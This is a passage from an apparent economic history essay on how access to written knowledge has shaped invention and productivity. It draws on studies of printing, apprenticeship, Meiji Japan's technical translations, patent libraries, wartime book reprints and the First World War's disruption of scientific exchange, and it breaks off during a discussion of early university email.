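These statistics don't show how printed books changed what scientists did. Eisenstein, who made the calculation about the Ripoli press, proposed an answer in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes added new mistakes every time they copied a text, so scholars in different cities could not be sure they were reading the same thing. Printers produced hundreds of nearly identical copies. Readers could compare several authorities side by side, report mistakes and expect the next edition to correct them. In 1543, for instance, the anatomist Vesalius published a list of errors in Galen, the ancient authority on the subject. Eisenstein also thought access to more books let scholars combine ideas that nobody had brought together before, much as Weitzman later described.

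The historian Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that presses did not make texts fixed or trustworthy. Early readers had good reason to doubt whether a printed book was complete, accurate or even written by the author named on it. Books became reliable only because generations of printers, booksellers and scholars protected their reputations, enforced trade rules and decided whom to believe.

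Plenty of evidence supports Johns's view of the trade. In 1496 a witness told the Venetian authorities that printers stole proofs of their competitors' new books and rushed out their own editions first. During the Reformation, according to Zhao, printers often put a false place of publication on the title page, so Wittenberg appears to have produced more than it did.

Even a pirated edition put hundreds of similar copies into circulation, which no scribe could do. Eisenstein is more convincing on how printing made comparison possible, and Johns on why readers came to trust the results. Mokyr distinguishes between obtaining knowledge and verifying it. Printers immediately made knowledge cheaper to obtain, but it became easier to verify only as other people built the means to check it. This would help explain why science grew mainly in places with universities and courts, where some people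 were able to judge it and willing to pay for it.

### Why national figures show no gain

Clark, who collected the English book prices, also looked for an effect of printing on economy-wide productivity and found none. Dittmar reports that Clark explained this by the very small size of the book industry and the fact that people did not buy vastly more books when prices fell. For example, if books had accounted for 0.1 per cent of all spending, and printers had become 2.4 per cent more productive every year for 140 years, total productivity would have risen by only about a third of 1 per cent.

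That calculation includes what readers saved on books but not what they did with the knowledge. Dittmar's city estimates are a way to measure the second part, and they do not contradict Clark. The 135 printing cities in the raw comparison had about 3.2 million inhabitants in 1500 and about 4.2 million in 1600. An effect of 0.19 log points would account for some 700,000 of the people living there in 1600, and an effect of 0.58 for 1.8 million. Europe had perhaps 80 million people at the time, so even the larger figure is about 2 per cent of the population. If those 1.8 million people earned 50 per cent more in the city than they would have in a village, average income would have risen by about 1 per cent, far less than the margin of error in any estimate of sixteenth-century incomes.

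Discoveries could have mattered more in the long run, but these figures would not show it. Dittmar thinks printing probably did little to spread industrial techniques in this period, because they still depended on skilled workers moving from place to place.

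## How did practical skill spread, and when was a book enough?

If industrial techniques travelled with skilled workers, they could spread only as fast as one person could train another, no matter how cheap books became. That would help explain why the Industrial Revolution began about three centuries after Gutenberg's press.

Most European craftsmen learned their trade as apprentices. Parents made a contract with a master, and the boy worked in the master's shop, usually for three or four years on the Continent and nominally for seven in England. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) describes how masters explained little and apprentices learned mainly by watching, copying and experimenting, which one historian calls "stealing with their eyes". Shipbuilders, clockmakers, lens grinders and metalworkers made major advances between 1500 and 1700, but few of these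 owed much to formal written knowledge.

### A model of apprenticeship

De la Croix and colleagues model progress in such an economy as the result of who learns from whom. Craftsmen differ in how cheaply they can produce. Apprentices can't tell in advance which masters are good, but those who train with several adopt the best method they have seen. They may then think of a method of their own, which they use if it is better still. Given the model's assumptions about how craftsmen differ, knowledge grows from one generation to the next according to a simple rule:

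k′ = (m + ν) × k

k is the stock of knowledge, measured so that doubling it halves the average craftsman's costs, and k′ is the stock a generation later. m is the number of masters each apprentice learns from, and ν is the quality of craftsmen's own ideas relative to what they were taught. If each apprentice has one master and nobody has a new idea, knowledge never grows. If each had two masters chosen at random, k would double every generation without anyone inventing anything.

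Few apprentices had several masters, partly because training was expensive and partly because parents had reason to be suspicious. A master could use a boy as cheap labour and teach him nothing. Parents would therefore send a son to a stranger only if someone could punish masters who cheated, and the model compares four ways of arranging this:

| Who enforces the bargain | Possible masters | Masters per apprentice | Productivity growth per 25 years |
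|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (family) | The boy's father | 1.00 | 0.29% |
| Relatives (clan) | Members of the extended family | 1.06 | 0.30% |
| The masters of the trade (guild) | Anyone in the trade, but the guild limits places | 1.06 | 2.14% |
| The courts (market) | Anyone in the trade | 1.08 | 2.87% |

De la Croix and colleagues set the cost of training in their model so that apprentices have the same number of masters under the clan and the guild. Productivity still grows seven times as fast under the guild. In a clan, a boy's uncles all learned from the same elders, so a second uncle has little to add to what the first taught, whereas an unrelated master may know something different.

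Even the faster rates are slow. Over three centuries, productivity rises by 29 per cent under the guild and by less than 4 per cent under the clan. Income per person does not rise over time in any of the four cases, because population growth absorbs the gains.

De la Croix and colleagues think that training in western Europe moved from the family to the guild during the Middle Ages and later to the market, while China, India and the Middle East relied on clans. In seventeenth-century London, relatives trained between 7 and 28 per cent of apprentices. After their apprenticeship, many young craftsmen worked as journeymen in other towns, where they learned local methods and taught their own. Nuremberg's metalworkers and Venice's glassmakers tried to stop this by making apprentices swear not to practise elsewhere, but they had no more lasting success than Gutenberg's circle, which tried to keep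 type-casting secret.

The model can reproduce Europe's lead over China in productivity growth, which was 2.5 per cent per generation between 1000 and 1820 on one set of estimates and considerably more on another. To do so, it requires apprentices to have had an average of 1.07 to 1.29 masters each, depending on the estimate and period. But nobody has counted how many masters apprentices had, and the modellers chose the cost of training to make the model match Europe's lead. The result therefore shows only that apprenticeship could have had a large enough effect to explain that lead.

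In this model, as in Lucas and Moll's, growth would eventually stop unless craftsmen kept inventing. Historians still dispute whether guilds helped at all. Technology advanced fastest after 1600 in Britain and the Netherlands, where guilds were relatively weak. The model is consistent with this because in it guilds do better than clans but worse than courts that enforce contracts between strangers.

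### Mechanics and the English textile industry

Books and ideas circulated throughout Europe, so their spread does not easily explain why industrialisation began in one country. Mokyr makes this point about the Enlightenment, in which many nations took part. He also notes that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts once suggested, only partly in jest, that Britain's lead may have been largely due to chance.

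In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) test which characteristics of English counties predict where industry grew between the 1760s and the 1830s. It grew in counties that began with low wages and many skilled mechanics. Literacy, banks and proximity to coal explained little. In an earlier version of the paper, Kelly and colleagues found that wages and mechanical skill strongly explained the growth of the textile industry across all 41 counties. Textile machines needed people who could build, adjust and repair them. People at the time also credited Britain's success to its artisans, especially metalworkers.

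With only 41 counties, it is hard to rule out that other differences between them explain the result. The comparison also cannot show whether books mattered to England as a whole. If manufacturers in every county could buy the same manuals, the manuals might have been essential everywhere without explaining why industry grew more in some counties than in others. A county's average literacy also doesn't show whether its mechanics and mill owners could read. There is good evidence that skilled mechanics influenced where industry grew, but it doesn't rule out a role for text.

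English apprenticeship may have produced so many good mechanics because it was flexible. Few masters enforced the legal term of seven years. In late seventeenth-century London, many apprentices left early, and 22 per cent of those who did moved to another master. *The Wheels of Change* (2022), which studies millwrights using tax records of apprentices from 1710 to 1750, before the factories appeared, names this flexibility as one of the underlying causes of Britain's advantage in skilled mechanics. The young James Watt was among the many who came to London to train. His later work on the steam engine depended on the craft skill of others, including the ironmaster John Wilkinson and the engineer William Murdoch.

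### Readers of the *Encyclopédie*

France provides better evidence that readers mattered. Diderot's *Encyclopédie* described contemporary science and technology at length, and a list of more than 7,000 subscriptions in 193 French cities survives from the mid-eighteenth century. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) uses subscribers per capita to measure how many people in each city took a serious interest in useful knowledge.

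Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once French industrialisation had begun. Squicciarini and Voigtländer find the same pattern in soldiers' heights, disposable income and industrial activity. More literate places were also more developed, but they did not grow faster. They suggest that ordinary workers' skills raise output with existing technology, while a well-informed elite helps a city adopt new technology, which matters most when technology is changing quickly. Data on British patents and a French survey of firms from the 1840s support this explanation, because the elite's knowledge raised productivity in industries that used innovative technology.

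Subscriptions to Diderot's *Encyclopédie* are better evidence of who read it than of the effect of reading it. According to VoxEU's *Knowledge elites, enlightenment, and industrialisation*, a substantial share of subscribers were progressive noblemen interested in science. They might have backed new industries even without the *Encyclopédie*.

In a doctoral thesis, Rosenberger uses sales of the *Encyclopédie* and of the French Academy of Sciences' description of industrial techniques to try to isolate the effect of the books themselves. Copies were easier to get in cities where booksellers could buy these works wholesale from the publishers, and that access may have had little to do with local industry. Rosenberger concludes that the encyclopedias caused cities to grow faster. This is more direct evidence that people could learn techniques from text, although the booksellers with good connections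 to publishers may have been in cities with good commercial connections generally.

The English and French results are similar in that average literacy did not predict industrial growth in either country, but a fairly small group did. This is consistent with Mokyr's estimate that a few thousand people carried technical progress. The group that stands out is mechanics in England and readers in France.

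### Technical books in Japanese

In 1870, a Japanese manufacturer who could read only Japanese had very little technical writing to learn from. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, counted books on agriculture, applied science, commerce, industry and technology in library catalogues for 33 languages. Of these books, 84 per cent were in English, French, German or Italian, and just 71 books were in Arabic.

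The history of Japan's first modern cotton mill shows how slow and difficult learning could be. The lord of a domain in southern Japan had an English book about cotton spinning, but his technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, could not read English. The lord sent the book to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch, which Ishikawa knew, and that took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa.

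Translating directly into Japanese was difficult because the language had no words for things like steam engines and telegraphs. Translators coined terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. In 1866, for example, the government translator Fukuzawa Yukichi combined the characters for "electric" and "message" to make *denshin*, "telegraph". But the terms were useful only if everyone adopted the same ones, and government-backed English–Japanese dictionaries of 1862 and 1871 helped to standardise them. About 100 new words a year had been entering Japanese. This rose to around 500 after the first dictionary and to over 1,000 after the second.

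The Japanese state then paid for much of the translation. Private publishers had little reason to pay for it, because a competitor could paraphrase the result. Juhász and colleagues identified some of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885, and 74 per cent of them were government employees. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese published by 1880 and 2,823 published by 1890. By then, only English and French had more technical books.

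Other governments, including those of eighteenth-century France and nineteenth-century China, had also supported translation, but not on this scale. Juhász and Steinwender say in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* that little research evaluates nineteenth-century industrial policies, so there are few studies to compare with the Japanese one.

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had the most to learn from British technology. They collected 460 English technical manuals, most of them from the middle of the nineteenth century, and compared their vocabulary with that of short descriptions of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each set of texts into a list of word frequencies, giving less weight to words that are common everywhere. They then scored the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which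 is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead scored lowest, at 0.007. Because the score uses only English texts, it does not depend on which industries Japanese translators thought promising.

Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher. Productivity in those industries grew 1.2 points a year faster, which adds up to a lead of about 35 per cent over 25 years. The export result holds when Juhász and colleagues exclude textiles or allow for how heavily each industry used steam power.

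These effects are large, but the productivity figures are estimates from trade records and an economic model, not measurements of factory output. They compare Japanese industries with one another, so they do not show how much the translations added to the country's overall growth. The patent score explains only about 11 per cent of the variation in export growth among 71 Japanese industries.

The comparison with other languages is weaker than Juhász and colleagues suggest. Outside Japan and the countries where most people spoke one of the four main technical languages, exports grew 7 points a year more slowly in industries that scored one standard deviation higher. In the countries where most people spoke one of those languages, the figure was 7.8 points higher, a net effect of only 0.8 points a year. Juhász and colleagues describe this pattern as similar to Japan's but smaller, though on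 these figures it is close to zero. They attribute the difference to Japan industrialising late and having more left to learn from British patents. That is reasonable, but it means the case for a large positive effect rests mainly on Japan.

The timing within Japan is more persuasive. Between 1875 and 1880, exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn, as they did in much of the non-industrial world. By 1890, export growth since 1875 had no clear relationship with how much an industry had to learn, and by 1895 the relationship was positive and statistically significant. This reversal came 37 years after Japan opened to trade and 27 years after the Meiji Restoration, the 1868 change of regime that began its major reforms, so neither event can easily explain it.

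Schooling is harder to rule out as an explanation. The share of boys in elementary school rose from 58 to 91 per cent between 1879 and 1890, and new colleges were training engineers. Juhász and colleagues argue that literacy changed too gradually to account for the sudden shift, but this increase took only eleven years, and educated workers would probably have helped the same industries most. The study is therefore better evidence for books combined with people able to use them than for books alone. It also cannot show that technical writing in the local language was necessary for industrialisation, because one country's success does not rule out other routes.

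How much a text can convey varies even within an industry. In *Spinning the Web* (2018), Juhász and Steinwender call cotton goods "codifiable" if a buyer can specify them in words. Merchants could order yarn or plain cloth by telegram, but buyers of finished cloth often wanted to see a sample, and the telegraph increased trade in finished cloth less than trade in yarn or plain cloth.

### Faster arrival and lasting gaps

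Japan was unusual in the nineteenth century, when most countries waited a long time for new technology. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study of 31 technologies that includes more recent digital and energy ones, puts the average at 41 years.

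Both studies found that newer technologies arrived sooner, so these averages combine long early lags with much shorter recent ones. Steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years after Britain, while computers reached Vietnam only 11 years after the United States. Cheaper communication probably helped shorten the lags, but trade, transport and schooling also changed over the same period, and adoption dates alone can't separate their effects.

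Poor countries now get new technology much sooner than they once did, but their incomes have not caught up with those of rich countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2022) study why, using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. They plot how use of each technology grew over time and find that the curves have much the same shape everywhere. A country's curve may start later, which is its adoption lag, or lie lower because the country uses the technology less intensively, even long after it has arrived.

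They attribute much of the divergence in the nineteenth century to lags, and the divergence in the twentieth to differences in intensity. A simple calculation shows why lags mattered so much at first. Suppose a country is always 100 years behind the technological leader but is otherwise identical. If the leader's income grows by 0.2 per cent a year, the follower is 18 per cent poorer. If the leader's growth then rises to 2 per cent and the lag stays the same, the follower eventually becomes 86 per cent poorer, even though it has lost no knowledge and learns as quickly as before. Cutting the lag to ten years would bring the gap back to 18 per cent.

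Adoption lags became much shorter, but poor countries still did not use new technologies as widely as rich ones. *How do new technologies diffuse* estimates that developing economies use them about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. A few firms in a capital city may use a machine for decades while most of the country's workers never use one. Comin and Mestieri relate intensity to barriers to adoption and to policies that distort particular industries. Cheaper transmission may let more people learn that a machine exists and how it works, but it does not remove those obstacles.

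### What a reader needed besides the text

Meiji Japan also spent heavily on other things that made translated books useful, beginning with schools. The national curriculum reserved at least 40 per cent of elementary class time for scientific subjects, more than any other country's at the time. By 1909, more than 90 per cent of new conscripts in 46 of the 47 prefectures could write a formal letter, and those with six years of schooling were expected to solve problems that required algebra. Widespread literacy may have mattered more in Japan than in the English counties because a Japanese manufacturer was much less likely to have an experienced mechanic nearby.

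Readers also needed the machines that the books described. Several large Japanese cotton mills ran their own training schools, where the textbooks were mainly translations of catalogues and instructions from the British machine maker Platt Brothers. A worker with the machine at hand could check each instruction against it.

Someone still had to supply the practical skill that machines and manuals did not provide. A purchasing agent for the Japanese government advised sending home a foreign instructor, "a live machine", with every machine it bought. The government eventually hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who provided 9,506 person-years of training, and it sent Japanese students abroad. Juhász and colleagues also cite a study of cotton mills in 1893 and 1898, which found that mills employing at least one college-educated engineer were more productive and earned higher returns.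 Better mills may have attracted engineers more easily, so the engineers may not explain the whole difference.

Finally, readers needed the money to apply what they had learned and a reason to do so. In England, low wages may have been part of the reason, because they made factories cheaper to staff. Japan's government could afford its schools, translators and instructors because of a land tax introduced in 1873, and by 1884 it collected eight times as much tax per person as China did.

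China later built up a large technical literature without the same result. It had about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, many of them translated from Russian. Yet income per person was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame the delay on two of Mao's campaigns, the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. The books were already in libraries when the Cultural Revolution ended and the government gradually began to let markets operate.

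## What happened to invention when access to knowledge was suddenly opened or cut off?

Japan acquired its technical books along with schools, machines and foreign instructors, so it is hard to tell how much difference the books alone made. Natural experiments can better isolate the effect of access, for example when a town got its first library or a war stopped journals from being delivered.

### Post offices

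In the early nineteenth century, most Americans dealt with no part of the federal government except the post office. In 1841, 79 per cent of federal civilian employees were postmasters. In *State Capacity and American Technology*, Acemoglu, Moscona and Robinson (2016) tested whether counties produced more patents after they gained post offices. They compared each of 935 counties with itself over time from 1837 to 1899, adjusting for population and nationwide changes.

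Patents rose after post offices opened, mostly with a delay of a decade or more. When a county with no post office and no patents got its first office, its patent count later rose by 0.18 on average. This figure falls to 0.05 after adjusting for differences in slavery, literacy, farming and manufacturing that may have put counties on different paths. The estimates imply that doubling the average county's post offices from 20 to 40 would raise its patents by 5 to 20 per cent.

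Patents did not rise before post offices opened, whereas we would expect an earlier rise if inventive counties had attracted the offices. The government also had its own reasons for choosing locations. In Oklahoma, for example, it often opened post offices before settlers arrived. But a growing local economy could have brought both post offices and patents, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation.

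Even if the post offices did cause the extra patents, cheaper knowledge may not be the reason. Inventors could mail their patent applications and models for free, so a new office made it easier to patent things they would have invented anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues use post offices mainly as a sign of a broader state presence, including courts and secure property rights. This makes their study weak evidence about knowledge transmission in particular.

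### Libraries

Between 1883 and 1919 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 public libraries across the United States. In *Knowledge Access*, Berkes and Nencka (2020) compare towns that built a library with towns that qualified and applied for a grant but never built one. According to an earlier version of the paper, *‘Novel’ Ideas* (2019), these other towns had received preliminary approval and then rejected Carnegie's offer. Patenting rose by 7 to 11 per cent in the towns with libraries over the next 20 years.

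This is a good comparison because both groups of towns had wanted a library. But towns that turned down a free building may have differed in other ways, such as having a council reluctant to spend money on public services. Public libraries also gave people newspapers, novels and a place to meet, so the result does not show which part of a library's services helped inventors.

Patent libraries are a narrower test because they added only access to patents. Before the internet, anyone who wanted to search the full American patent record had to travel to the Patent Office, hire an agent or visit one of the few libraries that held it. There were only 20 of these libraries in 1975, mostly in the Midwest and on the east coast. The Patent Office then set out to have at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997.

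Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared 45 of the new patent libraries with 267 other libraries in the same states that already held federal documents and so had much of what a patent library needed. In the five years after a patent library opened, inventors within 15 miles produced 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 people than expected from the comparison group, an increase of 18 per cent. Other ways of choosing the comparison group gave increases of 8 to 20 per cent. There was no increase more than 50 miles away.

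Libraries had to apply for the patent collection, so some may have applied because local invention was about to take off. Several facts count against this. Patenting had followed the same path in both groups before the patent libraries opened, and the order of openings was odd, with Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, getting theirs before San Francisco. Some librarians said they were attracted partly by the annual training in Washington. When Furman and colleagues limited the comparison to places that got a patent library later, patenting still rose by 13 per cent.

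They also examined the wording of the patents to see where the new ideas came from. Of the 3.4 extra patents per 100,000 people that they could classify, 1.9 contained a word that was new to the area but had already appeared in patents elsewhere. The number of patents containing a word new to all American patents did not increase. The libraries therefore seem to have helped inventors build on outside ideas, which is more than diffusion because a patent must claim something new. There is no sign that the libraries helped anyone open up a new field.

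The effect was largest in chemistry, where patents contain the most usable information. In a survey that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours in chemistry but only 3 in electrical engineering. A chemical patent can show the exact structure of a molecule, so a skilled reader has little left to guess.

Most of the benefit of the antibiotic Zithromax came from finding a molecule that somebody else had already discovered. By 1980 Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better version of erythromycin and was close to giving up. At the Patent Office, its chemists came across a patent from Pliva, a Yugoslav firm, for a molecule with the properties they wanted. Pfizer applied for a patent on a slightly modified version six months after Pliva's was published, and later licensed Pliva's invention. Sales of Zithromax peaked at $2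 billion a year.

Patent libraries were also cheap to run, at about $57,000 a year including salaries, according to a small survey in the early 1990s. With about 725,000 people, the average area in the study would have gained about 23 patents a year, or one for roughly every $2,500 the library spent. That figure excludes the inventors' own research, which would have cost far more.

### Cheaper books

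Research on wartime reprints examines individual books that became cheaper, rather than whole towns where a library made reading cheaper. In 1942 the American government seized German-owned copyrights and began licensing American publishers to reprint German science books. Each licence lasted six months, so no publisher could count on a monopoly. The publishers did not translate the books, because most American scientists could read German. Prices fell by an average of 25 per cent, and some fell much further. The price of a set of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry fell from $2,000 to $400, and the publisher sold more than 600 sets of the reprint.

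*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2017) counted the citations that 283 of these books, in chemistry and mathematics, received between 1920 and 1970. Authors writing in English, most of whom worked in the United States, had more to gain from the reprints than authors writing in other languages. English-language citations rose from 0.26 to 0.57 per book per year, while citations in other languages rose only from 0.30 to 0.39.

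American science was expanding after the war, which could have increased English-language citations to all work. Biasi and Moser therefore repeated the comparison for 247 Swiss books, which American publishers could not reprint because Switzerland was neutral. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) reports that, in the published version of the study, the reprinted books gained an extra 0.202 English-language citations a year, an increase of 67 per cent.

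Library records support the explanation that citations rose because more scientists could get the books. By 1956 a wide range of American libraries owned the reprinted German books, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Lending cards show that readers began borrowing the German books around 1946 and borrowed them most around 1955, which matches the rise in citations. Citations also increased more among mathematicians who worked within 25 miles of a copy.

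The comparison with Swiss books is less convincing than it looks because publishers chose which German books to reprint, and presumably chose the most useful. The German books received about four times as many citations per book as the Swiss ones over the whole period. By mid-1941 the war had also made it almost impossible to order books from Germany, so the reprints ended a shortage as well as making the books cheaper. This may be why Biasi and Moser estimate such a large effect of price. They find that each 10 per cent price cut brought roughly 40 per cent more citations, so a 25 per cent cut should have about doubled them.

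More citations do not necessarily mean more science, because a chemist who cites Beilstein might otherwise have cited a different handbook. Biasi and Moser also report that American patents drawing on the reprinted books rose by 15 per cent. That is closer to a measure of invention, but only 238 patents cited any of the books in the 50 years.

### When the war cut scientists off

The First World War had the opposite effect on access. It divided the leading scientific countries into two camps: the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how much this slowed the exchange of research by looking up the dates that Harvard's librarians had stamped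 on journals:

| Average delay in reaching Harvard | Before the war | 1917 | 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* (Germany) | 26 days | about 500 days | about 150 days |
| *Comptes Rendus* (France) | 21 days | about 45 days | 57 days |

Scientists also held far fewer international meetings, with 443 large congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to those to research from home. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the newer work and not just refusing to credit it.

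Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists by how much their field had relied on the other camp's best research, defined as the most-cited 1 per cent. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to such research were to work from the enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. The results for 8,734 university scientists imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year, relative to the biologists.

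Scientists in fields that had relied on research from the other camp also produced less of the most important work. Before the war, a scientist in such a field had about a one in a thousand chance each year of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. The estimated decline was just as large, so the chance almost disappeared. These scientists also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

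Strong evidence suggests that other wartime disruptions to research don't explain the results. The results hardly changed when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, or allowed for each country's war deaths. American scientists also showed a similar break in 1914, although no fighting took place in the United States. But the study can't separate the loss of journals from the loss of letters, visits and conferences, so it measures their combined effect.

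It is also puzzling that the gap in publications had not closed by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war. Scientists who had missed a decade of research may have found it hard to catch up, or fields that depended on Germany may have declined partly for some other reason.

Furman and colleagues cite a similar result from a study of inventions that the American government kept secret during the Second World War. The longer a patent stayed secret, the less likely later patents were to cite it.

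After 1990, the collapse of the Soviet Union gave Western mathematicians access to research they had not been able to see. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis found in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* that research teams then grew more in the branches of mathematics where Soviet work had been strong, and that their members became more specialised. The burden of knowledge theory predicts both changes when there is suddenly more to learn.

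### Did faster news help inventors?

In 1866 engineers completed the first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic. News between New York and Liverpool had taken a week or more by steamship and now took about a day. The economist Claudia Steinwender found that cotton prices in the two ports moved closer together and merchants shipped more cotton on average, because they no longer had to guess what British buyers would pay.

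These gains came from news such as cotton prices, which are worth knowing for a few days, whereas a chemical formula can be useful for decades. Telegrams were also a poor way to explain a machine, because telegraph companies charged by the word and could not send drawings.

Steinwender's results concern trade, not invention. Her work with Juhász on cotton textiles is more relevant, but it deals with trade and the spread of existing techniques. The telegraph may have encouraged invention indirectly by enlarging the markets for new products. Thomas Edison and other inventors started out as telegraph operators, but they benefited from working with electrical equipment, not from receiving messages sooner.

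The wartime journel deliveries suggest that a few weeks' delay matters much less to scientists than to merchants. French and British journals reached Harvard two to five weeks later than usual. Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own camp seem to have published less after 1914, but the estimated fall was about half as large as for those who had relied on the enemy camp, and it could be due to chance. If short delays do matter little to scientists, a technology that cut the delay from ten days to one would have done little for most research, even if it could have carried a whole paper.

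### The results side by side

Expressed as percentages, the main estimates are:

| Change in access | What the researchers counted | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many post offices in an average county | Patents | +5 to 20% | Post offices also made patenting easier |
| A Carnegie library | Patents in the town | +7 to 11% | Towns chose whether to build |
| A patent library | Patents within 15 miles | +18% (range 8 to 20%) | Libraries chose when to apply |
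| German science books 25% cheaper | English-language citations to those books | +67% | Readers may have switched from other books |
| German science books 25% cheaper | American patents drawing on those books | +15% | Very few patents |
| Loss of contact with the enemy camp | American biochemists' papers, relative to biologists' | About −33% | Scientists lost more than journals |

The estimated effects on patents are all fairly modest, mostly below 20 per cent. The wartime loss is larger, which is not surprising because scientists lost access to much of the world's best current research, while most inventors near a new patent library had other ways to learn.

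The patent library result is the most reliable evidence that access to written knowledge alone increases invention, because it comes from many separate library openings and the wording of the new patents matches that explanation. The reprint study is the best evidence that price matters, but its 67 per cent figure measures the use of particular books, not an increase in discovery.

### Who gained most?

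Better access seems to have most helped people who could already use the knowledge but had trouble getting it. Biasi and Moser (2021) find that the reprints allowed scientists at less wealthy institutions to build on the German books. Furman and colleagues compared places that got a patent library early with places that got one later. They found that patents rose by 22 per cent among firms and other owners with few earlier patents. The increase was 7 per cent among owners with many earlier patents, which could be due to chance.

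The Hinari programme, a more recent example, gives institutions in poorer countries free or cheap online access to health research. *Digital Access to Knowledge and Women in Science*, by Carpentier, Cuntz and colleagues, covers more than 600 institutions in 80 countries and finds that access raised women's share of the scientists who published.

The effect of losing access to knowledge depended on scientists' ability as well as their need. When the First World War cut scientists off from foreign research, the output of the more productive half fell by 5 to 15 times as much as that of the less productive half. These are absolute numbers, and the more productive half had more output to lose, so the proportional difference must be smaller. Even so, the best scientists evidently made heavy use of foreign research. The quality of the lost research also mattered, since losing access to the top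 1 per cent of papers did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 per cent.

Which fields gained most depended on what else readers needed to do their work. Price affected citations to the reprinted books more in mathematics than in chemistry. Biasi and Moser attribute this to the fact that a mathematician could start work with pen and paper, while a chemist also needed a laboratory. Patent libraries, however, helped chemists most, probably because chemical patents are so informative and many of the inventors worked for firms that already had laboratories.

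### Why local gains do not add up to national growth

A patent library raised local patenting by 18 per cent, but inventors may have moved there from elsewhere, so opening patent libraries across a whole country would not necessarily raise its patenting by as much. Furman and colleagues mention a study of American universities founded between 1839 and 1954, which found that towns chosen for a university produced 45 per cent more patents than the runners-up, mainly because the chosen towns became more densely populated. Some of the people who moved there would presumably have invented things elsewhere.

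Furman and colleagues also tested for relocation by checking whether patenting fell in the comparison areas nearest to each new patent library. They found a slight fall that was indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that relocation does not explain most of the effect. However, their test cannot detect inventors who are beaten to a patent. Only one applicant can patent a given invention, so if a library helps someone in Denver get there first, a rival in Boston may get no patent.

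The national effect is also small because each library reached few people. The 45 areas in the study had about 33 million inhabitants, roughly 14 per cent of the American population in the mid-1980s. If these areas had patented at the national average rate, and patenting had not fallen elsewhere as a result, an 18 per cent rise there would have increased national patenting by about 2.5 per cent.

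A generous assumption is that this permanently yielded 2.5 per cent more new ideas from the same research effort. In the earlier worked example, where φ = −2, productivity eventually rises in proportion to the cube root of effective research, so the gain would be 0.8 per cent, spread over many decades. Even an 18 per cent increase across the whole country would eventually raise productivity by less than 6 per cent.

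Extending access to everyone would probably bring smaller gains per person than these studies found. The people who visited patent libraries were mostly inventors and entrepreneurs, so a patent collection would do much less for a town without inventors. The scientists who used German chemistry books could read German and had spent years learning chemistry.

A permanent policy of cheap access could also weaken the incentive to produce knowledge. The American reprints did not have this problem, because the German authors had already written their books. But Biasi and Moser cite evidence that Italian states that adopted basic copyright in the nineteenth century produced more and better operas. Furman and colleagues warn that easier access to other firms' inventions might discourage spending on research.

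Local studies can also underestimate the national gain. They measure the difference between places with better access and places without it, so they miss any benefit that both receive. The more widely an invention is used, the more of its value they miss. Patients everywhere could take Zithromax, for example, no matter where its inventors had read the patent.

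## Did the internet speed up science and productivity?

The internet improved access to knowledge for whole countries, as a patent library had for one town. It is the closest precedent for free copying, because an online document costs almost nothing to copy or send. If copying and transporting documents had been the main obstacles to discovery, both science and productivity should have sped up. Many researchers did benefit, but productivity in the United States grew quickly for only about a decade and then slowed.

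### Email between universities

American universities got email in different years, so researchers can compare those that already had it with those that did not. BITNET, an early academic network, began with a link between the City University of New York and Yale in 1981. It carried messages and data files, and scholars in any field could use it.

*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) tracked joint papers between 270 American universities in seven electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. Of these universities, 66 had joined BITNET by 1984 and 225 by 1990. Once both universities in a pair had joined, they were about 40 per cent more likely to publish together in a given year, after adjusting for changes in research spending and other factors. This increase was large but started from a low base, since an average pair had only about a 1 in 750 chance of publishing together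 in these journals in any year.

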